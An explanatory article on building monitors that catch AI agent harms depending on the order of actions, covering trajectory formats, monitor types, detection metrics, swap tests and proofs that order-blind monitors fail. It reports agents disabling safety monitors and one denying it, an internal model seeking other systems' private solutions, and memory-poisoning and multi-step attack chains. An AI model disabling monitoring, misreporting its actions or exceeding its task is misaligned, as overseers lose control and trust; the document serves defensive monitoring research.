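# Monitoring AI agents for harms that depend on the order of their actions

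## Agents, their action records and the monitors that read them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs such as a shell, a mail client, a web browser or a database. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and its arguments, such as the path of a file to open. Software around the model runs the tool and returns the output as text, which the model reads before choosing the next call. One user request can lead to dozens of calls.

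An agent can do damage while carrying out a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the safeguards around the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further than the user would approve, misjudge what a command will affect, be hijacked by instructions planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own.

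A monitor is a program or model that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks the harmful ones. People can do this by approving each action, but they tend to stop reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were obviously dangerous.

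An order-dependent harm occurs when an agent takes certain steps in one order, but not when it takes the same steps in another. For example, an agent might read a password and then contact an outside server, or switch off a log and then change a setting. Someone who approved each step separately might have had good reason to approve them all.

The problem has become practical in 2026 because agents now run for hours or days, and OpenAI, Meta and Google all offer assistants that keep working in the background after the user has left (Shivam, *Chatbots to always-on AI*, 2026). In response, developers have begun to monitor whole records of actions, as OpenAI did with a long-running internal model (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

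### The trajectory

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's steps, each with a tool name, its arguments and the output that the tool returned. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it as

τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), with sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ),

where aₜ is the tool name at step t, uₜ the arguments and oₜ the output.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website will not deploy and to upload the session log to the hosting company's support site. The session log is a file on the user's machine where the software around the agent saves every tool output as it arrives. The agent's trajectory might look like this.

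| Step | Tool | Arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list files | the deploy folder | deploy.sh, .env, session.log |
| 2 | read file | deploy.sh | the text of the script |
| 3 | run command | deploy.sh, as a trial run | "authentication failed" |
| 4 | read file | .env | settings, including an access token |
| 5 | upload file | session.log, to the support site | "received" |
| 6 | send message | "I have uploaded the log" | "delivered" |

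Real records vary in what they include. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, also counts the user's requests and the agent's replies as events in the trajectory, and attaches to each tool call what the operating system observed: processes started, files modified, network connections opened. These observations matter when a tool call launches a script, because the script's own actions may not appear as tool calls. *AgentSpy* (2026) monitors agents from outside the agent process for this reason. It also notes that work comparing an agent's tool calls with a reference often ignores reads, because reads don't change the system's state. A record without reads would omit step 4, so it would not show that a token was in the log when the log was sent.

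### Two running examples

The first running example is steps 4 and 5, a credential read and an external network call. (A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to something.) In the table's order, the token enters the session log at step 4 and leaves the machine when the agent uploads the log at step 5. If the agent swaps the two steps, it uploads the log before the token enters it, so the upload contains a file list, a script and an error message, and the token stays on the machine. Both trajectories contain the same six steps, with the same arguments and outputs. They form a reordered pair, meaning two trajectories with the same actions in different orders, one harmful and one harmless.

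*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives an office example of the same problem. A user asks an agent to summarise a confidential quarterly document and draft a message about it. The agent retrieves the document, summarises it, drafts the message and sends it, and the user's permissions cover each call. If the message goes outside the company, the sequence as a whole leaks confidential information, but checking permissions one call at a time cannot detect the leak.

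In the second running example, an agent that administers a server disables logging and changes a setting, for example by adding an account to the list of administrators. If it disables logging first, the log does not record the new administrator, and anyone who reviews the log later will miss the change. If it adds the account first and then disables logging to move the log to a new disk, the log records the change. The second order is harmless only if someone wanted logging off and nothing important happens before it is turned back on.

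Agents have weakened monitoring during ordinary work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two cases from October 2026. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat application, and it interpreted this as permission to switch off alerts to OpenAI's security team. On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

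The headline slightly overstates what happened. Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026) includes a clarification from Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, that the monitoring tools were part of the code the agents were editing and that the monitors watching the agents themselves kept running. Neither outlet reports that an agent then used the missing alerts to hide a harmful change. The incidents are therefore real examples of agents disabling monitoring, and show that an agent can do this innocently, but they are not examples of the full harmful sequence.

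A monitor can block some actions regardless of their order. Anthropic's default rules, for example, list disabling logging among the actions to block. Such a ban works when the action is rare and seldom legitimate. It doesn't suit reading a credential, which most deployments require, or calling an outside server, which is also common and often legitimate.

### What different monitors receive

A per-action monitor scores each action without considering the actions before it. Anthropic's coding agent contains a very simple one, which is a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, including file reads. Calls to these tools go ahead without further checks. Such a list would allow the read of .env in either order, because the decision depends on the tool's name.

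A bag-of-actions monitor receives information about which actions occurred and how often, but not their order. Abbasi and colleagues built the input for one by turning each trajectory into a row of counts, one for each of the 103 tools in their training data. For the trajectory in the table, the row would have a count of two for file reads and one each for the listing, the command, the upload and the message. Swapping steps 4 and 5 would not change any of these counts.

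An order-aware monitor receives the actions in sequence, and its verdict can depend on that sequence. Abbasi and colleagues also trained a detector of this type, a gated recurrent unit (GRU). This small neural network reads the tool names one at a time and updates a running summary after each. A language model that reads the whole record as text is order-aware too. But a detector that receives the full sequence may still base its score on the presence of one suspicious tool, regardless of order.

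Monitors also differ in which columns of the table they get. Anthropic's classifier, the language model that judges the riskier calls, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool outputs, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back in, performance on its test set of overeager actions fell. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In the deploy example, the classifier would have to infer from the file name .env that step 4 exposed a token, because it doesn't receive the output that contains the token.

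The mathematical name for indifference to order is permutation invariance. A function is permutation-invariant if it gives the same output however one reorders the items of its input. *Robust Data-Driven Quasiconcave Optimization* (2025), a work on modelling choices under uncertainty, states the standard definition, which for a monitor f reads

f(σ(τ)) = f(τ) for every reordering σ,

where σ(τ) is the trajectory τ with its steps in the order that σ gives. In words, f(reordered trajectory) = f(trajectory).

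For many questions, ignoring order is desirable. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (2026) considers the task of deciding whether any symbol occurs twice in a sequence. The order of the symbols does not affect the answer, so they can be sorted first. "Did the agent pay any invoice twice?" has the same form, so a bag of actions with their arguments is enough to answer it. A bag of actions is not enough to answer "Did the agent read the token before it uploaded the log?", because that depends on order. Every bag-of-actions monitor is permutation-invariant by construction, and so is a per-action monitor that flags a trajectory whenever it flags any one step. Neither can therefore distinguish two trajectories that differ only in the order of their actions.

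### When the monitor gives its verdict

An online monitor judges each action when the agent proposes it, given what came before. *HARDE* (2026), which is about detecting risks while an agent runs, includes the instructions for one such monitor. This monitor receives the user's request, the trajectory so far and the next proposed call with its arguments. It returns a decision to allow or block the call, a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and a short reason. If it blocks the call, it also returns a short instruction to the agent.

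An online monitor and a per-action monitor both judge one action at a time, but an online monitor can also read earlier actions. Anthropic's classifier, for example, decides on a single call but reads earlier calls as well. When an agent writes a program to a file and later runs the file, the classifier can therefore evaluate the program as well as the harmless-looking command that starts it. In the deploy example, an online monitor that reads the history can stop the upload at step 5 because step 4 has already happened. If the order is reversed, it should allow both steps.

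A post hoc monitor evaluates a trajectory once, after it has ended. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector scores the record of each finished session, and an alert sends the session to a human analyst. Such a monitor can use the whole sequence, but even when it detects a hijacked session, the token is already gone. Anthropic's system uses an intermediate arrangement. When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the classifier reviews the second agent's full action history before the results go back, and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

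A monitor's score can depend on when it detects harm as well as whether it does. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes StepShield, whose Early-Intervention Rate grades monitors this way.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures recur in evaluations of monitors, and three of them are easiest to define with a table of counts. Abbasi and colleagues report the rates for a detector that combines tool counts with ten behavioural features, such as trajectory length. The table below shows the counts those rates give for 1,000 sessions, 20 of which are attacks, rounded to whole sessions.

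| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 188 | 792 | 980 |
| Total | 203 | 797 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 0.771, or about 15 of 20. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 0.192, or about 188 of 980. Precision is the share of the monitor's alerts that are real attacks, here 0.076, or about 15 of 203. The counts are rounded to whole sessions, so they don't reproduce the rates exactly. At this precision, an analyst would open about twelve harmless sessions for every real attack.

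Precision depends on how common attacks are, and the other two measures do not. If π is the share of sessions that are attacks, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

With π at 0.02, the formula gives the 0.076 above. With π at 0.5, the same detector has a precision of 0.80, although its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, well above 2%. Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. At a 2% attack rate, the detector's precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

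Most monitors produce a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Anthropic's two-stage classifier has a similar trade-off. Its fast first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the actions flagged by the first, cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The share of misses is the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. The 17% is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

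The fourth measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not account for how rare attacks are. The detector in the table of counts has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

Figures from different monitors may also be based on different units. Abbasi and colleagues count sessions, and Anthropic counts individual tool calls. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, the classifier wrongly blocks, on average, one in every 250 harmless calls it checks, and a long-running agent can make that many in a single session.

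## Deciding which orderings are harmful

Anyone building a monitor for order-dependent harms first needs a list of the orderings it should catch. The list can be short because most reorderings of an agent's actions change nothing that matters. To make the list, the builder marks the actions that could contribute to a harm, then tests pairs of marked actions by swapping their order.

### Marking the actions and swapping them

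The builder goes through the agent's tools and marks every call that reads a secret, changes a safeguard, grants approval, destroys data or sends data out. The builder should also mark calls that check something or read text from outsiders. The marks apply to individual calls rather than whole tools because what a call does depends on its arguments. For example, the same file-reading tool can open deploy.sh, which contains no secrets, or .env, which contains a token.

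Tool descriptions are a poor basis for the marks. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, although its code also sends usage data to a metrics module. They propose a program that analyses a tool's code and lists its effects, such as file writes and network connections. The analysis cannot determine which file a call will write to, because the path isn't known until the agent makes the call, so they add small sandboxes that check the path then.

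In the swap test, the builder runs a sequence of calls with fixed arguments twice in a copy of the system, starting from the same state each time but swapping two of the calls in the second run. The builder then checks whether the swap changes the final state or the information available to any later step.

The final state has to include what other people hold. In the deploy example, both orders leave the user's disk almost the same, but they leave the support site's server in different states.

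If the final state and the available information are the same in either order, the two calls are independent and the builder can drop the pair. Otherwise, the builder still has to decide whether one result is harmful and the other acceptable. For example, two edits to the same heading leave different headings depending on their order, but the difference is usually harmless.

The calls stay fixed so that the test examines the system rather than the agent's decisions. A live agent that read different outputs would often make different calls next, so the two runs would differ in more than their order.

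With n marked calls, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to test. A trajectory of 60 calls contains 1,770 pairs, but if only eight of the calls are marked, only 28 pairs need testing. If other calls lie between the two calls in a pair, the builder can move one of the two past its neighbours one at a time and see where the result changes.

Running each call without the other also helps, because two calls can be dangerous together in either order. The table shows how to interpret the four runs for calls A and B.

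| A alone | B alone | A then B | B then A | Cause of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmless | harmful | harmful | action A |
| harmless | harmless | harmful | harmful | the combination |
| harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless | the order |
| harmless | harmless | harmful | cannot run | the combination, in the only order possible |

An agent might copy customer records into an empty folder and make the folder public. Either step alone exposes nothing, but together they expose the records, whichever comes first. A bag-of-actions monitor could catch this harm by combination, which a per-action monitor could miss.

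### Six families of harmful orderings

The table below lists six families of ordering that are worth testing on most agents.

| Family | Harmful order | Harmless order | Fact that makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and send | read a secret, then send data outside | send, then read | whether the secret can get into what the agent sends |
| Safeguard and change | disable a safeguard, then make a change | make the change, then disable | whether the safeguard was running during the change |
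| Check and use | check a thing, alter it, then use it | alter, check, then use | whether the check covered the version in use |
| Action and approval | act, then get approval | get approval, then act | whether a refusal could still have stopped the action |
| Deletion and backup | delete, then back up | back up, then delete | whether a copy existed at the moment of deletion |
| Untrusted text and privileged action | read an outsider's text, then act | act, then read | whether the text could have influenced the action |

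A secret can get into an outgoing message through a file, such as the session log in the deploy example, or through the text that the model works from. Once the agent has read a token, the token stays in that text, and any later message could include it. Sending a message before reading a secret is therefore harmless only until the agent sends again. An agent that works for hours alternates between reading and sending, so many of its sends will come after it has read a secret, but most of those sends may contain nothing secret. To tell which ones leak, the monitor has to look at what the agent sent as well as when.

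For safeguards, the builder can borrow a list from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques published by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes version 19, from 28 April 2026, which splits the category Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, under Stealth the security tools keep running but fail to detect the attack. Under Defense Impairment, the attacker disables the tools, deletes or alters logs, or changes how logging works.

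The older entry for this behaviour was T1562, Impair Defenses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1562 Impair Defenses Mappings* lists its parts, which include disabling Windows event logging, the Linux audit system and cloud logs. A builder should mark any call that does one of these things. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, T1562 is now part of T1685, Disable or Modify Tools, and an organisation whose detection rules cite only the old category's number will be missing Defense Impairment, TA0112.

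MITRE's *Impair Defenses* defines the old technique as modifying parts of a system to hinder its defences, including those that defenders use to audit activity. This definition doesn't specify what the attacker does afterwards, so the monitor's builder has to add that second step by asking which later changes the safeguard would have recorded or blocked. If a second log on another machine records the same changes, disabling the first log may matter much less.

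Security engineers call the check-and-use family "time of check to time of use". For example, an agent might test a script, edit it and then deploy it, so the deployed version is untested. Editing the script before testing it avoids the problem. The order matters only when the edit and the test concern the same file, so a monitor needs access to the arguments as well as the tool names. The order also doesn't matter if the deployment tool accepts only the version that passed the test.

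Comparing final states can miss the harm when an action needs approval. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then asks a manager, who agrees. Apart from the times, the records show one payment and one approval, just as they would if the manager had agreed first. But when the agent paid, nobody had agreed yet, and a refusal would have come too late to stop the payment. This is why the swap test covers later steps as well as the final state. Some organisations allow approval after the fact for small sums, and for those sums neither order is harmful.

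If an agent deletes a folder and then runs the backup, the backup may fail. It may also succeed and replace the last good copy with an empty one, which is worse because the record shows a successful backup. If the storage keeps old versions, both orders are safe.

The untrusted-text family fits the swap test least well. If the calls are fixed, swapping their order usually leaves the final state the same, but it changes whether the model had read the outsider's text when it chose the privileged action, such as changing a permission. An agent that reads a web page and then changes a permission has usually done nothing wrong. The ordering shows only that the text could have influenced the choice, so it is a reason to examine the action more closely but is not in itself evidence of harm.

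### Published attacks that mix order with combination

Researchers have built collections of attacks in which each step looks harmless but the whole sequence does damage. Many of these attacks would fail the swap test, so they are not good examples of order-dependent harm.

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) created 483 chains of tool calls that end in harm. They used a language model to propose the chains, then ran the calls in a simulated environment and revised the ones that failed. Every call except the last had to look harmless on its own, and the last had to cause the harm directly. They argue that a monitor must read the full sequence to discover the attacker's aim, though they did not test monitors built to read sequences.

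In their main example, an agent compresses an important document into a ZIP archive, deletes the original and then deletes all ZIP archives, so no copy survives. The three calls have six possible orders. In three of them, the agent deletes the original before compressing it, so the compression fails and the document is lost.

In the other three orders, every call can run. If the agent compresses the document first, the document is lost whichever deletion comes next. But if it deletes the old archives, then compresses the document, then deletes the original, a copy survives in the new archive. This three-call chain therefore contains both kinds of harm, because the two deletions are harmful in combination, while the compression and the archive deletion are harmful in only one order.

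The categories in the collection also point to several causes. Li and colleagues divide the chains among ten kinds of failure. In 51 chains, the agent calls a tool before it has complete information, which is an ordering failure if the information arrives later and an omission if it never does. Another 55 involve incorrect arguments, and 47 involve failing to make a necessary call.

Some chains may not need their earlier steps. On 390 of the cases, attacks that used the full conversation succeeded 95.1% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed the earlier conversation and made a single request for the final goal, 72.8% still succeeded. This suggests that in many cases the last call accounts for much of the harm, but it doesn't prove that the last call was harmful alone, because the agent could take several steps in response to the single request. An auditor could settle the question for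 most of the collection by trying every order, because 409 of the 483 chains have only two or three calls.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a mathematical account of harm by combination. It describes a system by its set of capabilities, such as "has the token" or "can contact an outside server", and by rules of the form (S, T). A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in S also gains those in T. Starting from a set A, one applies the rules repeatedly:

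C₀ = A, and Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T whose S lies entirely within Cᵢ.

The process stops when it adds nothing new, and the result is the closure of A. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe when combined. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule requires both capabilities, but their union produces f. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old and presents the work as a formal treatment for AI agents.

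The closure is the same whichever order the agent gains its capabilities in, because it depends only on which capabilities the agent has, and Spera assumes that the agent never loses one. In the deploy example, the framework classifies the agent as unsafe once it has the token and can contact an outside server, even if it uploaded the log before reading the token. That is a reasonable warning about what the agent could do next, but it does not distinguish the harmful trajectory from the harmless one. The assumption that capabilities are never lost also makes the framework a poor fit for cases where an agent deletes backups or switches logs off and on again.

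Spera also measured how often ordinary tasks contain conjunctive dependencies, meaning steps that need two or more earlier results together. Of 900 trajectories from two public datasets, 42.6% contained at least one. These trajectories are not attacks, so the figure is not an estimate of how common harmful combinations are. The same team processed both datasets, and Spera lists replications on two more datasets as pending.

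### Swaps that cannot run

Dependencies of this kind limit the swap test because a call cannot move ahead of another call whose result it needs. For example, an agent that learns a document's ID from a search cannot open the document by that ID before it has searched. If a call needs the results of two searches, the searches can usually swap places, but the call cannot move ahead of either.

Li and colleagues designed such dependencies into STAC by instructing the model that wrote the chains to make each call a prerequisite for the next. If the model had always followed this instruction, no two neighbouring calls could be swapped. The document example does not follow it, because the two deletions can run in either order.

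If two calls can both succeed only in the harmful order, a monitor can detect the harm by checking that both succeeded. The builder should check that the reverse order is impossible. For example, an agent that remembers a document's ID from an earlier session can open the document without first searching for it. To test such a pair, the builder can put the ID in the starting state so that both orders can run.

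A call may also start too early without failing. Spera compared call-scheduling methods on recordings in which parallel branches finished at different times. A simple workflow planner launched calls before all their inputs were ready in 38.2% of the conjunctive cases. The builder should check whether a call with missing inputs stops with an error or continues with incomplete information. If it continues, the test should still include the reverse order.

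### Cases from real and tested agents

OpenAI described its long-running internal model in July 2026, after pausing access to it. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve on its own. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

It is unclear whether order caused the problem. OpenAI did not compare the trajectory with a reordered one, and some later steps used the output of earlier ones, so many reorderings could not have run. The case is stronger evidence for judging actions together than for judging their order. In response, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but it did not report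 a rate.

Adam and colleagues describe a case where order does matter. A user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and then to publish the new project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file contains a private key, so the agent leaks the key when it publishes. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, but don't report how often it happens.

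If the agent published the project first and copied the file afterwards, the key would stay on the user's machine, at least until the agent published again. But the user asked for the steps in the harmful order, and the project might not work without its configuration file. The swap test identifies the cause of this leak, but the practical fix is to remove the key before publishing.

Studies of order can also include missing steps. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether malicious preferences in an agent's long-term memory could change how it carried out later tasks. Their "Order" category covers workflows with a safe sequence, such as checking the risk of a payment, verifying the user, paying and then logging the payment. With malicious memory, agents departed from the safe sequence in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials, depending on the model and the software framework.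 They never did so with harmless memory or no memory.

These percentages may overstate how often agents reorder steps. Xu and colleagues' formal definition requires a step to come after one it should precede, but their recommended scoring rule also counts a missing step as a success for the attacker. In the example they print, the agent pays without running either check, and a bag-of-actions monitor could detect the missing checks.

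*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists inserting, omitting, substituting and reordering steps as separate ways to hijack an agent's workflow, and counts a case as reordering only if the same steps run in a harmful order. An auditor can apply this distinction by comparing a harmful trajectory with the safe one. If the number of calls to any tool differs, the agent has added, omitted or replaced a step. If the counts match but an argument differs, the argument may be the cause. If both runs began from the same state and made the same calls with the same arguments, the harm must come from the order.

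## Why a monitor that ignores order cannot tell the two cases apart

A post hoc monitor that ignores order gives both members of a reordered pair the same score, so it flags both or neither. This provably holds whatever the monitor's training data or size.

### The proof for one pair

A per-action monitor scores each step and then combines the scores. Suppose it gives the six steps of the deploy example the scores 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10, where 0.60 is for reading .env and 0.50 is for the upload. The sum is 1.40 and the maximum is 0.60. If the agent uploads the log before reading .env, the 0.50 comes before the 0.60, but the sum and the maximum stay the same.

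Let g(s) be the score of step s, which depends only on that step. Reordering the trajectory then reorders the scores without changing any of them. The sum and the maximum of the scores don't depend on their order, so a monitor that uses either one gives the two trajectories the same overall score, and any threshold flags both or neither.

The same argument applies to a bag-of-actions monitor. The two trajectories have the same action counts, so any function of the counts gives them the same result, whether that function is a simple rule or a large neural network.

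Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, describe a form that includes all these monitors:

f(τ) = ρ(φ(s₁) + φ(s₂) + … + φ(sₘ)).

The function φ turns each step into a list of numbers, the model adds up the lists, and the function ρ turns the total into a score. To count actions, φ puts a 1 in the position for the step's tool and a 0 in every other position, so the total lists how many times each tool was used. To average the per-action scores, φ returns each score with a 1, so the total contains the sum of the scores and the number of steps, and ρ divides the sum by the number of steps. A maximum is the limit of a weighted average as the highest score's share of the weight approaches 1.

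Adding the φ values discards their order, however complicated φ and ρ are. Since φ(s₄) + φ(s₅) equals φ(s₅) + φ(s₄), ρ receives the same total for both members of a reordered pair.

Zaheer and colleagues also prove the converse, that every permutation-invariant function of a set can be written in this form if the items come from a countable collection, as tool calls written as text do. The proof numbers the possible items 1, 2, 3 and so on, and φ maps item c to 4⁻ᶜ. A set containing items 1 and 3 then has the total 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64, and no other set has that total. Because each total identifies one set, ρ can map it to the function's value for that set.

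This encoding needs a small change for trajectories because an agent can repeat an action. Four copies of item 2 add up to 1/4, the same as one copy of item 1. If no trajectory has more than M steps, replacing the 4 with M + 1 removes the ambiguity. The converse therefore holds for bags as well as sets, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by finding a permutation-invariant design of another form.

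A monitor that ignores order cannot be perfect if even one harmful sequence of actions becomes harmless when reordered. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves a general version of this for any property a monitor might check. If two situations look the same to the monitor and only one has the property, the monitor must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

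### AUROC on a set of reordered pairs

A permutation-invariant monitor has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a test set made only of reordered pairs. AUROC is the average over all comparisons of a harmful trajectory with a harmless one, where each comparison counts as 1 if the harmful one scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and, by the usual convention, one half if they tie.

Suppose there are N pairs, and both trajectories in pair i have the score fᵢ. Comparing the two trajectories in a pair always gives a tie, which counts as one half. For two different pairs i and j, we compare the harmful trajectory of i with the harmless one of j, and the harmful trajectory of j with the harmless one of i. If fᵢ and fⱼ differ, one comparison counts as 1 and the other as 0. If they are equal, each counts as one half. Both cases average one half, so the average over all N² comparisons is 0.5.

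This argument holds however the monitor produces its scores, so more training data or a larger model cannot help. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for attacks that an adversary spreads over several sessions. If everything the monitor receives has the same probability distribution during an attack as during harmless work, the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, whatever its capacity.

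Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested this kind of limit on language models. The models read an assistant's reply to a customer and had to decide whether it contained another customer's data. In one condition, Xu drew both customers' values at random from the same pool, so nothing in the reply could show whose value it was. All nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4, scored at chance. Newer models would do no better in that condition, because the information they need isn't in their input.

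### A thousand sessions with the same actions

Suppose 1,000 sessions contain the same actions, and 20 of them have the harmful order. A monitor that ignores order gives all 1,000 the same score. If it is deterministic, it flags all of them or none. To flag only some, such a monitor must choose at random, for example to send a sample to an analyst.

Since the choice is unrelated to the order, the monitor flags, on average, a share q of both the harmful and the harmless sessions. Its expected recall and false-positive rate are therefore both q.

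| Share flagged | Sessions flagged | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2% |

Substituting q for both rates in the precision formula gives the same result. Precision is πq / (πq + (1 − π)q) = π, where π is the share of harmful sessions. The monitor can find more harmful sessions only by sending proportionally more harmless ones to the analyst. Abbasi and colleagues report the same precision, 0.020 at a 2% attack rate, for a detector that assigns scores at random.

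### The least possible error on mixed data

In practice, only some bags of actions occur in both harmful and harmless sessions. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the error of any classifier that must give the same label to an input and its transformed versions, such as an image and its mirror image. Here, the transformed versions of a trajectory are its reorderings.

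A permutation-invariant monitor has to give one verdict for each bag b. If it flags the bag, it is wrong about all the harmless sessions with that bag, and if it doesn't, it is wrong about all the harmful ones. The best it can do is choose the verdict that is wrong less often, so

error ≥ Σ_b min(P(b, harmful), P(b, harmless)),

where P(b, harmful) is the share of all sessions that have bag b and are harmful, and P(b, harmless) is the corresponding share for harmless sessions. The bound is tight, because a monitor that gives every bag its majority label reaches it.

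An invented set of 10,000 sessions shows how the bound works.

| Bag of actions | Harmful | Harmless | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential read and upload | 20 | 980 | 20 |
| Logging disabled and administrator added | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| All other bags | 0 | 8,950 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 30 |

The lowest possible error is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. The monitor reaches it by flagging every session in the logging row and no others. Despite this low error rate, it misses all 20 credential leaks, which are a third of the harm.

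The error rate gives equal weight to a missed attack and a false alarm. If a missed attack is w times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag a bag when w times the number of harmful sessions in it exceeds the number of harmless ones. For the credential row, the monitor should flag only if w is above 49.

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless sessions that the monitor correctly clears, is less affected by how rare attacks are. Xu gives an upper bound for it:

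balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap, over all sets of inputs, between the probability that a harmless session falls in the set and the probability that a harmful one does. A monitor's balanced accuracy is ½ plus half of this gap for the set of inputs it clears, so it is at most ½ + TV/2. A permutation-invariant monitor's output depends only on the bag, so when harmful and harmless sessions have the same distribution of bags, TV is 0 and the monitor's balanced accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

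Flagging both of the first two rows in the table gives the best balanced accuracy, about 95%, with 100% recall and a false-positive rate of about 10%. But the monitor still cannot distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones within either row, and only 60 of its 1,050 alerts (5.7%) are for harmful sessions. A monitor can therefore score well on a mixed test set without being able to detect order.

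Wang and colleagues tested their bound on images of printed digits. They trained a network to give an image the same label after certain rotations and reflections, including a half turn, which turns a 6 into a 9. The bound limits its accuracy to 50% on those two digits and 90% overall. The measured accuracy was slightly higher, at 92.5% overall, 63% on the 6s and 76% on the 9s. They suggest that in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6, so the network could use the difference. In the same way, a monitor that ignores order can benefit from small differences between two cases that are supposed to differ only in the order of their actions.

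### Designs that lose the order unintentionally

A developer can record every step in sequence and still build a monitor that ignores their order. This often happens when a model that needs fixed-size input has to handle trajectories of different lengths.

One common method computes an embedding for each step, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the step's text, and then averages the embeddings. *Trajectory Guard*, a system for detecting unusual agent behaviour, began with a version of this method (*Trajectory Guard*, 2026). The paper attributes that version's poor results to averaging, which dilutes an unusual step among ordinary ones, rather than to the loss of order.

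*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), which is about choosing test tasks for coding agents, points out that an average cannot distinguish trajectories that differ only in the order of their steps. Its method adds the embeddings of the first, middle and last steps to the average and standard deviation, but this restores only part of the order. In the six-step deploy example, the method takes step 4 as the middle, so swapping steps 4 and 5 changes the result. If four more steps followed, the middle would be step 6, and the same swap would not change the result.

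Summary features can lose the order of an agent's actions, just as tool counts do. Besides counts, Abbasi and colleagues gave their detectors features such as the number of different tools, the share of calls that write something, and the average and maximum length of the outputs. Putting the same steps in a different order changes none of these.

Counting short runs of consecutive actions keeps some of the order. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a classifier to predict whether an agent will pass its task, using runs of up to n actions. With n = 1, the classifier receives an unordered bag of single actions. With n = 2, it also receives pairs of consecutive actions, and with n = 5, it receives runs of up to five.

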